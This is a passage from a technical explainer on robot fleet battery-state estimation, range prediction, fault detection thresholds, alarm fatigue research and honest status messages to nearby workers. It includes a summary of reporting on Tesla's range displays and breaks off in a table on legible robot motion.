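Each σ is a standard deviation, roughly the typical size of the error, in points of charge. Suppose the count in the example stands at 45 percent with a standard deviation of 5 points, while the voltage correctly indicates 25 percent, with an uncertainty of 10 millivolts. In a cell whose voltage changes by 4 millivolts per point, that uncertainty equals 2.5 points of charge. The gain is then 0.8, and a single correction lowers the estimate to 29 percent. On an LFP plateau with 1 millivolt per point, the same 10 millivolts equal 10 points, so the gain is 0.2 and the estimate falls only to 41 percent.

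Repeated corrections bring the charge estimate closer to the true value as long as the voltage errors are random and cancel out. But the filter gradually turns a constant error in the battery model into an error in the charge estimate. Guo and colleagues tested how much this matters, using public laboratory data from a small LFP cell run through three simulated driving patterns. Before any filtering, their model's voltage differed from the measured voltage by 26 to 42 millivolts. They compared an ordinary extended Kalman filter, which handles curved relationships, with their own design, in which a second filter estimates the model's voltage error and subtracts it.

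| Test temperature | Ordinary filter, error in points | With the second filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 °C | 5.23 | 0.38 |
| 25 °C | 1.43 | 0.08 |
| 50 °C | 4.59 | 0.14 |

These are root-mean-square errors, averages that give large misses extra weight. In the cold test, the ordinary filter was sometimes off by more than 7 points. It drifted in the middle of the range and recovered near full and near empty, as the shape of the curve suggests.

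The results in the last column look almost too good. Guo and colleagues calculated the true charge by counting current from a known starting level. A second filter that can correct for nearly any voltage mismatch makes the estimate rely heavily on the current count, so its close agreement with another count from the same data is less surprising than it looks. The three tests varied temperature and driving pattern but did not include an aged cell or a current sensor that reads 0.2 amperes low. The ordinary filter's errors of 1 to 5 points are probably a better guide to what a decent system achieves on a healthy LFP pack, and a neglected system can do much worse.

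### How much the battery can still hold

To correct the capacity in the formula, the software has to estimate it, which it can do by dividing the charge drawn by the change in state of charge. If a robot draws 16 Ah while going from 90 percent to 40, its capacity is 16 divided by 0.5, or 32 Ah. But both percentages are estimates. If each could be off by up to 5 points, the true change could be anywhere from 40 to 60 points, and the capacity anywhere from 27 to 40 Ah. The same data would fit a 40 Ah battery in perfect health and one that has lost a third of its capacity.

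A health figure of "81 percent" on a technician's screen is often more precise than the data can support. "Between 70 and 90 percent, last full discharge in March" would be more useful. Discharging the battery from full to empty gives a much firmer figure, but takes the robot out of service for several hours. The section on testing discusses this method further.

Ageing reduces a battery's capacity and also raises its internal resistance, so an old pack's voltage drops further when the motor draws a lot of current. Two robots with the same charge and capacity can therefore behave quite differently on a ramp.

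### From charge to distance

Estimating range also requires an estimate of how much energy the robot will use per metre. In *ORangE*, Tiwari, Xiao and colleagues (2019) broke down a mobile robot's energy use, built two range estimators from that breakdown, and tested them on physical robots indoors and outdoors. Driving accounts for only part of the energy used, because computers and sensors draw power even when the robot stands still.

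The 8 Ah left in the example pack, at 25.6 volts, is about 205 watt-hours. Suppose the electronics use 30 watts, and driving at 1 metre per second uses another 60 watts when the robot is empty or 150 when it is loaded. An empty robot can travel about 8,200 metres without stopping, or about 6,100 metres if it spends half its time waiting for people to clear the way. A fully loaded robot that never waits can travel about 4,100 metres. Because the same charge allows all three ranges, readers can't interpret a range figure without knowing the load and traffic it assumes.

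### Turning charge into a promise

Dana wants to know whether this robot will get her water to the dock, and the software can honestly give her only a probability. Suppose it estimates that 8 Ah of charge are left, with a standard deviation of 1.5 Ah, and the job needs 6 Ah. The margin is 2 Ah, or 1.33 standard deviations, so if the errors follow a normal distribution, the chance of finishing is about 91 percent. Among 40 robots on such a job, three or four would run out of charge on the way.

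For a 99 percent chance of finishing, the margin has to be 2.33 standard deviations, or about 3.5 Ah. The robot would need either 9.5 Ah on board or a job that takes no more than 4.5 Ah. The original 2 Ah margin would also be enough if a better estimate of the battery's charge reduced the standard deviation to 0.86 Ah. The charge the job will use is uncertain too. If the 6 Ah estimate has a standard deviation of 1 Ah, the combined standard deviation rises from 1.5 to 1.8 Ah, and the chance of finishing with the original margin falls to about 87 percent.

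Research on robot planning has used probabilities like this for some time. *CARE* (2019) defines a battery's reliability as the probability that it has not run flat by a given time. *meSch* (2024) considers robots that must meet a mobile charging robot whose position is uncertain. Each robot keeps enough energy to reach the farthest point in the 95 percent confidence region for the charger's position, so the reserve grows as that position becomes less certain.

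This arithmetic does not correct for a bias that the software leaves out. The faulty meter in the example shows 45 percent of 40 Ah, or 18 Ah. A job that needs 6 Ah, with the same standard deviation, would appear to leave a margin of 12 Ah, or eight standard deviations. The screen would show success as certain when the real chance is 91 percent.

Larger margins also have drawbacks. Robots that stop early do less work, and keeping every robot near 100 percent to be safe will weaken the batteries sooner. *Robust Optimal Task Planning to Maximize Battery Life* (2025) points out that batteries lose capacity even while sitting at a high charge. The paper's method schedules charging and idle time together, so that a robot has enough charge for uncertain tasks but doesn't stay full longer than it needs to.

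### What to put on the screen

| Display | What a coworker learns from it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| "25%" | Roughly whether the battery is high or low | The same 25% is 8 Ah in this pack and 10 Ah in a new one |
| "200 minutes" | When the robot may stop | True at this robot's average current, but only about 70 minutes with a full load and no pauses |
| "6,100 m" | How far it may get | Depends on load, slope and waiting, and few people know the length of a route in metres |
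| "Can finish this job" | The answer to the question she has | Hides the chance of failure that the designer accepted |
| "25%, give or take 5" | How far to trust the figure | Needs a moment's thought, and leaves out any bias that the software does not include |

Jung, Sirkin and colleagues (2015), in *Displayed Uncertainty Improves Driving Experience and Behavior*, found that electric car drivers had a better experience and drove better when the display showed the uncertainty in its range estimate. Schlüter (2017), in *Range anxiety in potential electric vehicle users*, interviewed 18 people with little experience of electric cars, who worried about unfamiliar units and wanted to be able to adjust the display. Their worry about units is a reason not to have robots report in ampere-hours outside the workshop.

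The result of Jung and colleagues fits an operator's screen better than Dana's, because a driver watches one gauge for an hour and can slow down to save charge, while Dana only glances at a robot that she neither drives nor plans for. For her, "Can finish this job" is the best of the five, provided that it accounts for the robot's current load and the trip to a charger afterwards. Somebody must also choose how likely the robot must be to finish before it shows this message. The robot in the example shows "Can finish" at a threshold of 90 percent but not at 99 percent. A 90 percent threshold may be enough for a run with empty crates, but it is too low for carrying blood samples or using a ramp.

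### When the display flatters on purpose

All the errors so far could occur even if the designers meant to show the right number. Others come from a decision about what to show, and these can be recognised by checking whether the system holds a better figure than the one it displays.

Smoothing is the mildest case. An estimate that flickers between 24 and 26 percent distracts people without giving them useful information, so averaging it over a minute does no harm. But when a weak cell forces the system to correct its estimate from 40 percent to 12, a display limited to falling one point a minute takes at least 28 minutes to catch up, and until then it shows more charge than the system estimates.

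A hidden battery reserve protects people only while they don't count on it. Once operators learn that a robot showing "0%" can run for another ten minutes, they will plan to use those minutes, and the reserve will run out sooner than they expect when the battery is colder or older than usual.

Range is the most tempting figure to overstate, because buyers compare ranges. The best-documented case comes from cars. The central claim of Reuters' July 2023 investigation, *Tesla created secret team to suppress thousands of driving range complaints*, rests on one unnamed person familiar with the early design of Tesla's dashboard software. According to this person, Tesla decided about a decade earlier, for marketing purposes, to show "rosy" projections when the battery was well charged and more realistic ones once it fell below 50 percent. A buffer of about 15 miles beyond zero was meant to keep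 drivers from getting stranded when the number began to drop faster. The source said the directive came from the chief executive, Elon Musk. Reuters could not establish whether Tesla still used such software.

Outside measurements are consistent with this account but don't prove it. The analytics firm Recurrent collected data from more than 8,000 Teslas in 2022 and 2023, and the dashboards almost always showed over 90 percent of the official range, in both hot and cold weather. Recurrent explains elsewhere that the display converts battery percentage into miles at a fixed rate of energy use. That alone would make the winter figures optimistic, even without a special rule above 50 percent. The car's navigation system gave a second estimate that allowed for temperature and was more realistic than the main display's, though still too high.

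The buffer below a reading of zero was not dependable either. After Tesla complained that the car website Edmunds had ignored this buffer, Edmunds drove six Teslas past a displayed range of zero. Only two reached their advertised range, and the testers found no fixed reserve.

Range displays can also underestimate. Recurrent's tests found that the display in Hyundai's Kona usually underestimated the car's range. The direction of an error is still weak evidence of motive. The meter that divides by 40 also overestimates, by more each year, through neglect alone. To tell neglect from deliberate overstatement, an investigator needs the design records or an account from someone involved in the design.

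Tesla's handling of range complaints is in some ways more like a robot fleet's status reporting than its range display is. Reuters describes a team in Nevada that the company set up in 2022 to cancel service appointments about range. The team received up to 2,000 cases a week, and managers told staff that every cancelled appointment saved about $1,000. Most of the cars probably needed no repair. But late that year, according to one source, managers told advisers to stop running remote diagnostics, and the advisers went on telling thousands of customers that nothing was wrong without having run those tests.

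Neither Tesla nor Musk answered Reuters' detailed questions. Owners sued, and Tesla called their claims "unmeritorious". In March 2024 a federal judge in California sent the owners to individual arbitration without ruling on the merits, as Scarcella reported in *Tesla drivers lose US class action bid in battery range cases* (2024). *Tesla Driving Range Class Action Claims Head to Arbitration* reports that in a second case, against Musk personally, a judge in Massachusetts sent most of the claims to arbitration and dismissed the rest, without needing to decide whether the plaintiffs had a valid claim.

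South Korea fined Tesla about 2.1 million dollars in early 2023 for range claims on its website, after government tests showed that the cars lost up to half their advertised range in the cold. Musk and two local executives signed a public admission that the advertising was exaggerated. The case did not cover the range shown on the dashboard. In October 2023, Krisher (2023) reported in *Elon Musk's Tesla is getting subpoenas from the Justice Department, it says* that US prosecutors were also asking about vehicle range. Tesla's *Commitments and Contingencies*, from the annual report filed in January 2026, no longer names range among the topics of government requests, and states that to Tesla's knowledge no agency in any ongoing investigation has found wrongdoing. An Australian class action over range and other matters was still active in August 2026, according to *Tesla Australia Self-Driving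 Class Action Update* (2025).

Range estimates changed in January 2024, when new US rules required carmakers to test cars in their default driving mode. TimesLIVE (2024) reported that Tesla cut its estimates across its lineup, including from 637 to 578 kilometres for the Model S Plaid. Two months earlier, Recurrent had seen the range displayed on one Model 3's dashboard drop from 576 to 535 kilometres. A uniform test condition seems to have changed the figures more visibly than the lawsuits did. Robot buyers can likewise specify the load, slope, temperature and battery age at which a vendor must state the range.

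### When the battery fails near people

A robot with a flat battery is a problem for whoever is nearby, and that person may never have looked at its screen. In a hospital corridor, the robot can stop a bed from getting past. Many robots have brakes that engage when the power fails, so people can't simply push the machine aside, and a coworker who tries may hurt her back.

A battery cutout would be worse halfway down Dana's ramp, because the motor could no longer slow the robot and the worn brake would have to stop 200 kilograms of water by itself. Neither a low battery nor a worn brake would be an emergency alone, so a system that grades each fault separately could show just two minor warnings.

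A robot can also drop its load when its battery runs out. An electromagnet or a suction cup with an electric pump lets go when it loses power, unless the designer has added a backup supply or a mechanical catch. If a robot's gripper can fail this way, its low-battery warning should include an instruction to stand clear of the load.

A battery can also fail before it is empty. During the first test drives of the kart, Stockhammer and colleagues saw the voltage of its cold cells sag under load until the low-voltage alarm went off, although the battery was not empty. The same can happen to a robot in a cold store when it starts up a ramp. Its screen may correctly show 40 percent a second before it shuts down, because a charge percentage doesn't measure how much power the battery can deliver at that moment.

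A damaged or overheated lithium cell can heat itself until it burns, whatever its charge. The useful warnings are a rising temperature, a cell voltage that differs from that of neighbouring cells, swelling, and smoke. In February 2019, a fire destroyed the online grocer Ocado's automated warehouse in Andover, England. Ocado traced it to an electrical fault in a battery charging unit, which set fire to a robot's plastic lid. Even accurate battery reports from every robot might have given no warning, so a fleet that reports on fire risk has to cover its charging stations too. It also has to tell coworkers "Keep away and call the fire service", without relying on anyone to read a temperature.

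## Detecting a fault and deciding whom to tell

A fleet can warn people about a fault only if a sensor or test has picked it up and someone has arranged for the right person to be told. On Dana's robot, the physical fault is a worn brake pad, and the symptom is that the robot takes longer to stop. A detector, meaning a sensor and the program that reads it, registers the symptom. Diagnosis then assigns a cause, which might be a worn pad, oil on the brake disc or a heavy load. If the evidence meets the threshold for reporting, a message goes to a recipient.

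If any of these steps fails, Dana sees the same green light. The brake may show no symptom because the motor does all the slowing. The software may attribute a long stop to the load. Or it may identify the fault but send the report only to the inbox of a technician who starts at seven in the morning, three hours after Dana loads the water.

### Picking up the symptom

The simplest detector compares a reading with a fixed limit, such as a pad thickness of 3 millimetres or a motor temperature of 90 °C. Limit checks need little computing power, and anyone can see why one went off, but they tend to react late and don't account for operating conditions. A motor temperature of 80 °C may be normal for a loaded robot in July, but in a cold store it suggests that something is dragging on the wheel.

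Two sensors that measure the same thing can check each other. Brorsson, Ceder and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure-based Autonomous Mobile Robots for Internal Logistics*, describe three robots that carry mufflers to the assembly line in a Volvo truck factory. Ceiling cameras measure each robot's position once a second, and between measurements the robot tracks its movement from its motors. If the motors indicate 1.5 metres of travel and the cameras 1.1, a wheel may be slipping on oil, or somebody may have knocked a camera out of line. Two sensors alone can't show which is wrong. A third can identify the faulty one by agreeing with the other, unless the same problem, such as dust, affects two of them. *When Your State Estimator Has Lost The Plot* (2026) adds that comparing complete position estimates scales poorly, because it requires several reliable estimators.

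With only one sensor, the software can compare the reading with a prediction. Engineers call the difference a residual. According to *UAV-SEAD* (2026), which presents a collection of drone anomalies, such methods rely on the assumption that a large residual indicates a fault. Suppose Dana's robot tests its friction brake by stopping on level ground. A good brake should slow it from 1.5 to 0.75 metres per second in half a second. The worn brake slows it only to 1.05, so the residual is 0.30 metres per second.

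To judge whether 0.30 is a lot, the software compares it with the normal scatter. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives a measure for this, which for a single reading is

$$\text{NIS} = \frac{(\text{measured} - \text{predicted})^2}{\text{expected variance}}$$

NIS stands for "normalized innovation squared", where "innovation" means the residual. If the speed normally scatters by 0.1 metres per second, the variance is 0.01, and a residual of 0.3 metres per second gives an NIS of 9. With a healthy brake and a correct model, the NIS would exceed 3.84 in only 5 percent of checks, so 9 is suspicious. But if the model leaves out the 200 kilograms of water, a heavy load will look like a worn brake. The robot also can't compute this residual while the motor is slowing it down, so it has to use its friction brake on purpose from time to time.

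Learned anomaly detectors need no hand-written model. They train on recordings, labelled or unlabelled, and flag whatever departs from the normal pattern. A detector trained on the motor currents of healthy robots might pick up a failing wheel bearing well before the motor gets hot. But a new floor coating also changes the currents and will set off the same alarm. If many robots in the training data already had worn bearings, the detector will treat wear as normal. Its output is typically a score for how unusual the data are, so a person still has to find the cause.

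All these detectors run checks far more often than people want alerts. A check that wrongly fails 5 percent of the time and runs ten times a second would produce 1,800 false alarms an hour. Designers therefore require a symptom to persist before the robot raises an alarm, or they set a much stricter limit. If a robot runs one independent check a minute during an eight-hour shift, limiting false alarms to 5 percent of shifts means each check can wrongly fail only about once in 9,400 times.

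### What the self-checks miss

Safety engineers express how much a machine's self-checks catch as diagnostic coverage, the share of dangerous failures that they detect. Schneider Electric's *DC*, a glossary entry based on the safety standard IEC 61508, splits the rate of dangerous failures into a detected and an undetected part. The undetected part is

$$\lambda_{DU} = \lambda_D \, (1 - DC)$$

where λ<sub>D</sub> is the rate of all dangerous failures and DC is the coverage. If a fleet has 20 dangerous brake failures a year, 90 percent coverage leaves two of them undetected and 60 percent leaves eight. Keyence's *PL Parameters* lists the grades in the machinery standard ISO 13849-1: "low" from 60 percent, "medium" from 90 and "high" from 99. Anything under 60 percent counts as "none", even though it may catch more than half of the failures.

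A proper brake test covers more than the coil check that produced "Brakes checked: OK". SEW-Eurodrive's *Diagnostic coverage (DC)* describes a brake test that detects, among other faults, a brake that stays applied and one that stays open. It classes the first as a safe state, because the machine can't move, and the second as dangerous.

A self-check with 90 percent coverage can still miss one kind of fault every time. Suppose a fleet has 20 brake failures, 18 caused by worn pads and two by oil on the disc. A thickness sensor that detects every worn pad but never detects oil has 90 percent coverage, yet a robot with an oily disc will pass its self-check every morning.

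The figure also doesn't measure how long a fault goes undetected. A robot that tests its brake once a day can work for almost 24 hours with a brake fault that its designers count as detectable. The calculation also leaves out dangerous failures that nobody thought to list. High coverage doesn't mean that anybody near the robot hears about the faults the robot detects.

### How probable a fault must be

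Detectors can rarely show for certain that a fault exists, so someone has to choose how probable it must be before the fleet control reports it. For example, if the operator receives a warning about a drive motor that is working properly, checking it wastes 5 minutes. If nobody is warned about a failing motor, the robot breaks down in an aisle, which takes up 200 minutes more than an early repair would have.

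Let *p* be the probability that the motor is failing, given everything the system has measured. On average, a warning then costs (1 − *p*) × C<sub>false</sub> and silence costs *p* × C<sub>miss</sub>. The warning is cheaper when

$$p \, C_{\text{miss}} > (1 - p) \, C_{\text{false}}, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

If a false alarm wastes 5 minutes and a missed fault wastes 200, the system should report any fault with a probability above 5/205, or 2.4 percent. It should therefore report many faults that are probably not there, and make that uncertainty clear in the reports. At 3 percent, an honest report would read "Motor may be failing, please check", because "Motor failure" overstates the evidence.

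The threshold for reporting the same motor can differ by recipient. If a technician can check it during a service that is already due, a false alarm wastes perhaps 1 minute and the threshold falls to 0.5 percent. A motor with a 1 percent chance of failing then belongs on the technician's list but not on the operator's screen.

Whoever estimates the harm from each kind of error largely determines the threshold. An employer who counts only lost working time might put a missed brake fault at 200 minutes too, ignoring the injury to anyone standing on the ramp. If the same fault is put at 20,000 minutes, the threshold is 0.025 percent.

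Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, an experiment on finding mines with an automated aid, used two equally sensitive settings of a detector. In 100 trials, half of them with a mine, one setting produced 6 false alarms and 11 misses, and the other produced 12 false alarms and 5 misses. Both were right 83 percent of the time. But if each false alarm took up 5 minutes and each miss 200, the first setting's errors would take up 2,230 minutes and the second's 1,060.

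Designers of safety equipment usually prefer false alarms to missed faults. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* calls this the fail-safe approach, in which alarms go off at the slightest deviation and most turn out to be false.

### Why a good detector gives mostly false alarms

Suppose the motor detector catches 95 percent of failing motors and gives a false alarm for 5 percent of good ones. Ten of every 1,000 robot-shifts (one robot working one shift) involve a failing motor.

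| | Failing motor | Good motor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 9.5 | 49.5 | 59 |
| No alarm | 0.5 | 940.5 | 941 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Only 9.5 of the 59 alarms are real, or 16 percent. When there is no alarm, the motor is failing in about one case in 1,900. Most alarms are false because good motors outnumber failing ones by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate among the good ones produces many false alarms. A site that runs 40 robots for three shifts a day would get about seven alarms daily, one of them real.

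A vendor could truthfully advertise this detector as 95 percent accurate, but a detector that never gave an alarm would be 99 percent accurate, since 990 of the 1,000 motors are good. Site managers should instead ask what share of alarms are real and what share of faults go unreported.

Each alarm has a 16 percent chance of being correct, which is still far above the 2.4 percent threshold. Following up all 59 wastes about 250 minutes on good motors and prevents 1,900 minutes of breakdowns. But an operator who walks over to six robots will typically find nothing wrong with five of them.

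Catching more faults barely raises the share of alarms that are real, which would be only 17 percent even with perfect detection. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5 percent to 1 percent raises the share to 49 percent. Alternatively, giving each robot with an alarm a second, independent test of the same quality would raise it to 78 percent, but would miss another half a fault on average. Two tests on one robot are seldom fully independent, because the heavy load that caused an error in the first may cause one in the second.

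Better maintenance makes each alarm less likely to be real. If the site halves the number of failing motors, false alarms stay about as frequent, so the share of alarms that are real drops to 9 percent. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) makes the general point that even a detector with few errors gives mostly false alarms when faults are rare.

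The most serious faults can't be safely ruled out when no alarm sounds, either. If a brake detector performed like this one, a robot whose alarm hadn't sounded would still have about a 0.05 percent chance of a bad brake. That is twice the 0.025 percent threshold from the 20,000-minute example, so someone would have to check the brakes by hand every shift, whether or not the alarm sounded.

### What people do with alarms

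Psychologists have studied responses to imperfect alarms mostly in simulated cockpits and control rooms. They distinguish compliance, which is acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which here means leaving things alone when there is no alarm. False alarms should weaken compliance, and missed faults should weaken reliance. When false alarms lead people to respond slowly or not at all, researchers call it the cry-wolf effect, and hospital and control-room staff call it alarm fatigue.

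Manzey and colleagues ran four experiments with 256 people. In the first, 56 students ordered chemicals for a simulated plant while a monitor showed a red or green light for each container of finished product. When the light was red, they could send the container back or let it pass, but they could not check it. The students were split into five groups, in which 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of the alarms were real, and each group was told its percentage after a practice round. By the last 100 containers, the 10 percent group was responding to about 16 percent of its alarms, while the 70 and 90 percent groups responded to nearly all of theirs. Of the 35 people in the 10, 30 and 50 percent groups, 16 ignored more than 90 percent of their alarms.

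In that game, anyone whose alarms were real only 10 percent of the time did best by ignoring them all. A correct decision earned two points and either a false alarm or a miss lost two, so the threshold formula gives 50 percent. Ignoring every alarm would be a costly mistake with the motors, where a miss costs 40 times as much as a false alarm. If operators answered 16 percent of their alarms at random, they would attend to only one or two of the nine or ten failing motors the detector had found.

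In the second experiment, 80 other students could inspect the container's data before deciding. Each check took about eight seconds, during which they could not order chemicals. Participants almost never ignored alarms. Even in the 10 percent group, most people checked nearly every alarm, and the group made the right decision on 98 percent of alarms. Across the three groups with the least reliable alarms, participants placed 19 percent fewer orders than their counterparts in the first experiment. Lengthening the check to about 14 seconds changed little, but participants ignored more alarms when they had a third task.

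This is a good argument for fleets to show a quick check next to each alarm, such as a live camera picture or a plot of the motor current. Such a check would help an operator at a desk much more than it would help Dana, who has a queue behind her and nothing to inspect.

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) compared false alarms with misses directly. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a gauge that was hard to read. One group had no aid, and one had an aid that announced every failure correctly. The other two groups each had an aid that was right 60 percent of the time. Over 80 trials, half of them with a failure, each of these two aids made 32 errors, which were all false alarms for one aid and all misses for the other.

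| Aid | Seconds to respond to a real failure that the aid announced |
|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.41 |
| Misses only | 0.37 |
| False alarms only | 1.69 |
| None (all failures) | 0.91 |

Misses did not reduce compliance. When the miss-prone aid sounded, people believed it at once. People with the false-alarm aid responded more slowly than people with no aid. They also steered worse in the quiet seconds before any alarm, with an average error of 243, against 182 for the miss-prone aid and about 100 to 130 for the groups with a perfect aid or no aid. The difference from the miss-prone group could be chance, but the difference from the perfect-aid group is too large for that. False alarms had damaged reliance on the aid as well as compliance with its alarms, since people apparently kept glancing at the gauge when they had no need to.

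The aid prone to false alarms also sounded in 72 trials and the miss-prone one in only eight, so Dixon and colleagues acknowledge that the interruptions alone may have done some of the harm. Manzey and colleagues saw no such spillover in their first experiment, where people trusted the green light however many of the red ones were false. In their second, where people could check, they checked green lights more often as soon as the share of correct ones fell from 98 to 93 percent. Coworkers may therefore rely on a fleet much less after a few missed faults, if they find out about them.

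Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, pooled 22 studies of people doing two tasks at once. When the share of alarms that were real rose by one percentage point, the share that people obeyed without checking rose by about 0.74 points. People switched from mostly checking to mostly obeying when around 70 percent of alarms were real, though only three of the studies supplied the data on checking. The motor detector is far below that level, with 16 percent of its alarms being real.

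The findings are less consistent outside such tasks. In the driving study *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored the warnings at both high and low reliability, and the study cites simulator experiments in which compliance hardly changed with the number of false alarms. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) surveyed 26 air traffic controllers about false collision alerts. Nineteen reported more workload and ten reported a poorer grasp of the situation, but these are the controllers' own impressions.

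The closest experiment to a robot fleet is probably the one in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, in which Wickens, Dixon and colleagues gave people alarms about the health of a simulated drone. As Dixon and colleagues summarise it, frequent false alarms drew people's eyes to the raw gauges and away from their other work. But the participants sat at a screen, and no machine could run into them. It is reasonable to guess that a picker in an aisle would come to ignore a robot's beeping at the same rate, but these experiments do not test that.

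Telling people how often alarms are false may help if the numbers are easy to use. Schuler describes a study by Hoffrage and Gigerenzer in which 48 physicians estimated how likely a disease was after a positive test. They were right in 10 percent of cases when given probabilities and in 46 percent when given counts of patients. So an operator should find "one in six of these alarms is a real fault" easier to use than a detection rate and a false alarm rate.

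### One fault, several messages

Brorsson and colleagues report interviews with four operators and four truck drivers at the Volvo factory, held two months after a field test. The operators generally felt safe and found the robots largely predictable, but the truck drivers worried about collisions and unclear status. The robots stop when something blocks their path and don't steer around it, so a driver who meets a stationary one has to work out whether it is broken or waiting for the truck to move. Eight people in one factory can't establish how common this is, but the resulting recommendations of status feedback and training to suit each kind of user are sensible.

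If Dana's robot failed a brake test at 3:40 in the morning, the fleet control might send these messages:

| Recipient | Message |
|---|---|
| Coworker | "DO NOT LOAD. Keep off the ramp below this robot. Help is on the way." |
| Operator | "T-117, top of ramp: brake too weak. Order water-0932 stopped. Close the ramp and send someone with wheel chocks." |
| Technician | "Braking 0.9 m/s² at 03:40, level floor, no load. Was 1.2 on 4 November and 1.5 in August. Pad reading 4 mm, last updated 21 October." |
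| Site manager | "Three of 40 robots failed a brake test this month. One had an overdue pad change." |

The message to Dana specifies where not to stand but omits the cause and probability of the fault. A coworker with two seconds to react can't weigh a 16 percent chance of a fault, so the designer has to decide beforehand whether that chance calls for a "Do not load" warning or none.

The technician needs the evidence, partly to be able to disagree with the diagnosis. Here the pad reading is four weeks old and contradicts the braking test. A message that said only "Replace brake pad" would leave this out, and if the real problem were oil on the disc, the new pad would soon slip too. The message should also list earlier false alarms from the same test, for the same reason.

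The coworker's warning should come from the robot's own screen, light or loudspeaker, since Dana doesn't see the fleet control and the wireless link may be down. The operator should confirm receiving the message. If no confirmation arrives within a minute or so, the message should go to somebody else, since the desk may be empty at 3:40. The robot should report that "help is on the way" only after a person has accepted the job, because the report is false until then.

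### Faults that are partial, passing or unexplained

Many robots keep working at reduced capability after a fault, which engineers call degraded operation. *Toward the Cognitive–Physical Limits of Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes a self-driving racing car that compares its sensor readings with predictions. Each difference, or residual, has a "degraded" limit and a higher "critical" one. For position, the car makes an emergency stop only if the residuals for its satellite receiver and laser scanner exceed the critical limit at the same time, so a single bad sensor doesn't stop it. After one of them fails, however, the car drives on much as before without a backup, and an observer would see no difference.

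Software can hide a fault by compensating for it. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* recommends automatically giving a misbehaving sensor less weight, which keeps the robot's position accurate while the sensor gets worse. Checking the position error therefore won't reveal the fault until the other sensors fail too. The same book suggests keeping a health score for each sensor, and a technician should be able to see it. A coworker needs a message only if the robot's behaviour changes. "Moving slowly, sensor fault" is enough to stop people from trying to hurry it along.

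Intermittent faults come and go. In the book's example, a camera's readings occasionally fail the check during a storm while the radar works normally. Indoors, the cause might be a loose plug or late-afternoon sun through a dock door. A test that runs once at start-up is unlikely to catch these faults. If a fault is present 1 percent of the time, one test a day for a hundred days has only a 63 percent chance of catching it at all.

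If the robot reports each dropout separately, the operator gets many alarms that disappear before anyone looks, and people may learn to ignore them. A count works better, such as "Scanner lost signal 17 times this shift, mostly at Dock 4". For a brake or a scanner that protects people, it is safer to keep the warning on until a technician has cleared it, even if the latest reading looks normal.

Sometimes the honest result of a self-check is "unknown". The test may not have run because the robot never stood on level ground, or a learned detector may have flagged a vibration that matches no known fault. *When Your State Estimator Has Lost The Plot* observes that most methods target known disturbances and that a resilient robot must also cope with failures nobody modelled. For an unfamiliar vibration, "Unusual vibration, cause unknown" is a better report than the closest match from a list of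 faults, because a technician who reads "wheel bearing" will check the bearing even if the fault is elsewhere.

The designer also has to decide how to handle a robot with an untested brake. In the fleet where 20 of 1,000 robots had worn brakes, a robot that missed the test had a 2 percent chance of a worn brake. Based on the motor costs, that is too low to warn the operator but well above the 0.5 percent threshold for telling the technician. Given any realistic cost of an injury, it is also high enough to keep the robot off the ramp. A display with only "OK" and "Fault" has no category for untested robots, and the designer will probably put such a robot under "OK".

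Robots also clear many faults themselves, by retrying a grip, restarting a program or waiting for a motor to cool. Reporting each one to Dana would make the important reports harder to notice. But the cause of a cleared fault may remain. A motor that overheated once a week in the spring and now overheats four times in a shift will probably fail before long, even if it restarts each time after cooling for ten minutes. The technician can see this pattern only if the log keeps the cleared faults with their times.

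A fault can also have effects that last after it clears. Suppose a robot loses track of its position for three seconds and puts down a pallet during that time. It then recovers and works normally, and its error list is empty. The operator still needs to hear about the fault, because the pallet may be in front of a fire door.

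## Showing where the robot is going and what it will do next

A robot that is working correctly can still hit someone who expects it to turn left when it is about to turn right. In *How to Communicate Robot Motion Intent*, Pascher, Gruenefeld and colleagues (2023) reviewed 77 papers on how robots show what they are about to do and counted 172 signals of intent. Some signals showed the planned movement. Others drew a person's attention before the robot moved, displayed a state from which people could guess the robot's next movement, or indicated that the robot needed help, for example with a closed door.

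### Predictable and legible movement

People who already know a robot's goal need something different from its movement than people who are trying to work out its goal. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) call motion predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and legible if it lets an observer infer the goal quickly and confidently.

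An operator who has just sent a robot to Dock 4 expects it to drive straight there. But if Dock 3 is right beside Dock 4, a straight path won't show Dana, who hasn't seen the order, which dock the robot is heading for until it has almost arrived. If the robot steered slightly away from Dock 3 on its way to Dock 4, its path would look odd to the operator but clearer to Dana. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, compare this with handwriting, which people make neater for others than for their own diaries.

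Their model assumes that people expect a robot to be efficient. If it seems to be taking a detour on the way to one dock, an observer will suspect that it is going to another. The probability that the observer assigns to a goal *G* is

$$P(G \mid \text{path so far}) \propto \frac{\exp\left(-C - V_G(Q)\right)}{\exp\left(-V_G(S)\right)} \, P(G)$$

Here *S* is the starting point, *Q* is the robot's present position, and *C* is the cost of the path between them. V<sub>G</sub> is the lowest possible cost of reaching *G* from the point in brackets, and P(G) is the probability the observer gave *G* before the robot moved. Dividing each goal's result by the sum for all goals turns the results into probabilities.

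If the cost is path length in metres, the fraction depends only on the detour, the extra distance the path so far would add to a trip to *G*. Suppose a robot starts at (0, 0) and is heading for Dock 4 at (3, 4). As far as Dana knows, it is equally likely to be heading for Dock 3 at (−3, 4). Both docks are 5 metres from the start. The table compares three ways of driving the first 2 metres, after which the robot goes straight to Dock 4.

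| Position after 2 m | Detour if bound for Dock 4 | Detour if bound for Dock 3 | Probability of Dock 4 | Whole trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2), straight ahead | 0.61 m | 0.61 m | 0.50 | 5.6 m |
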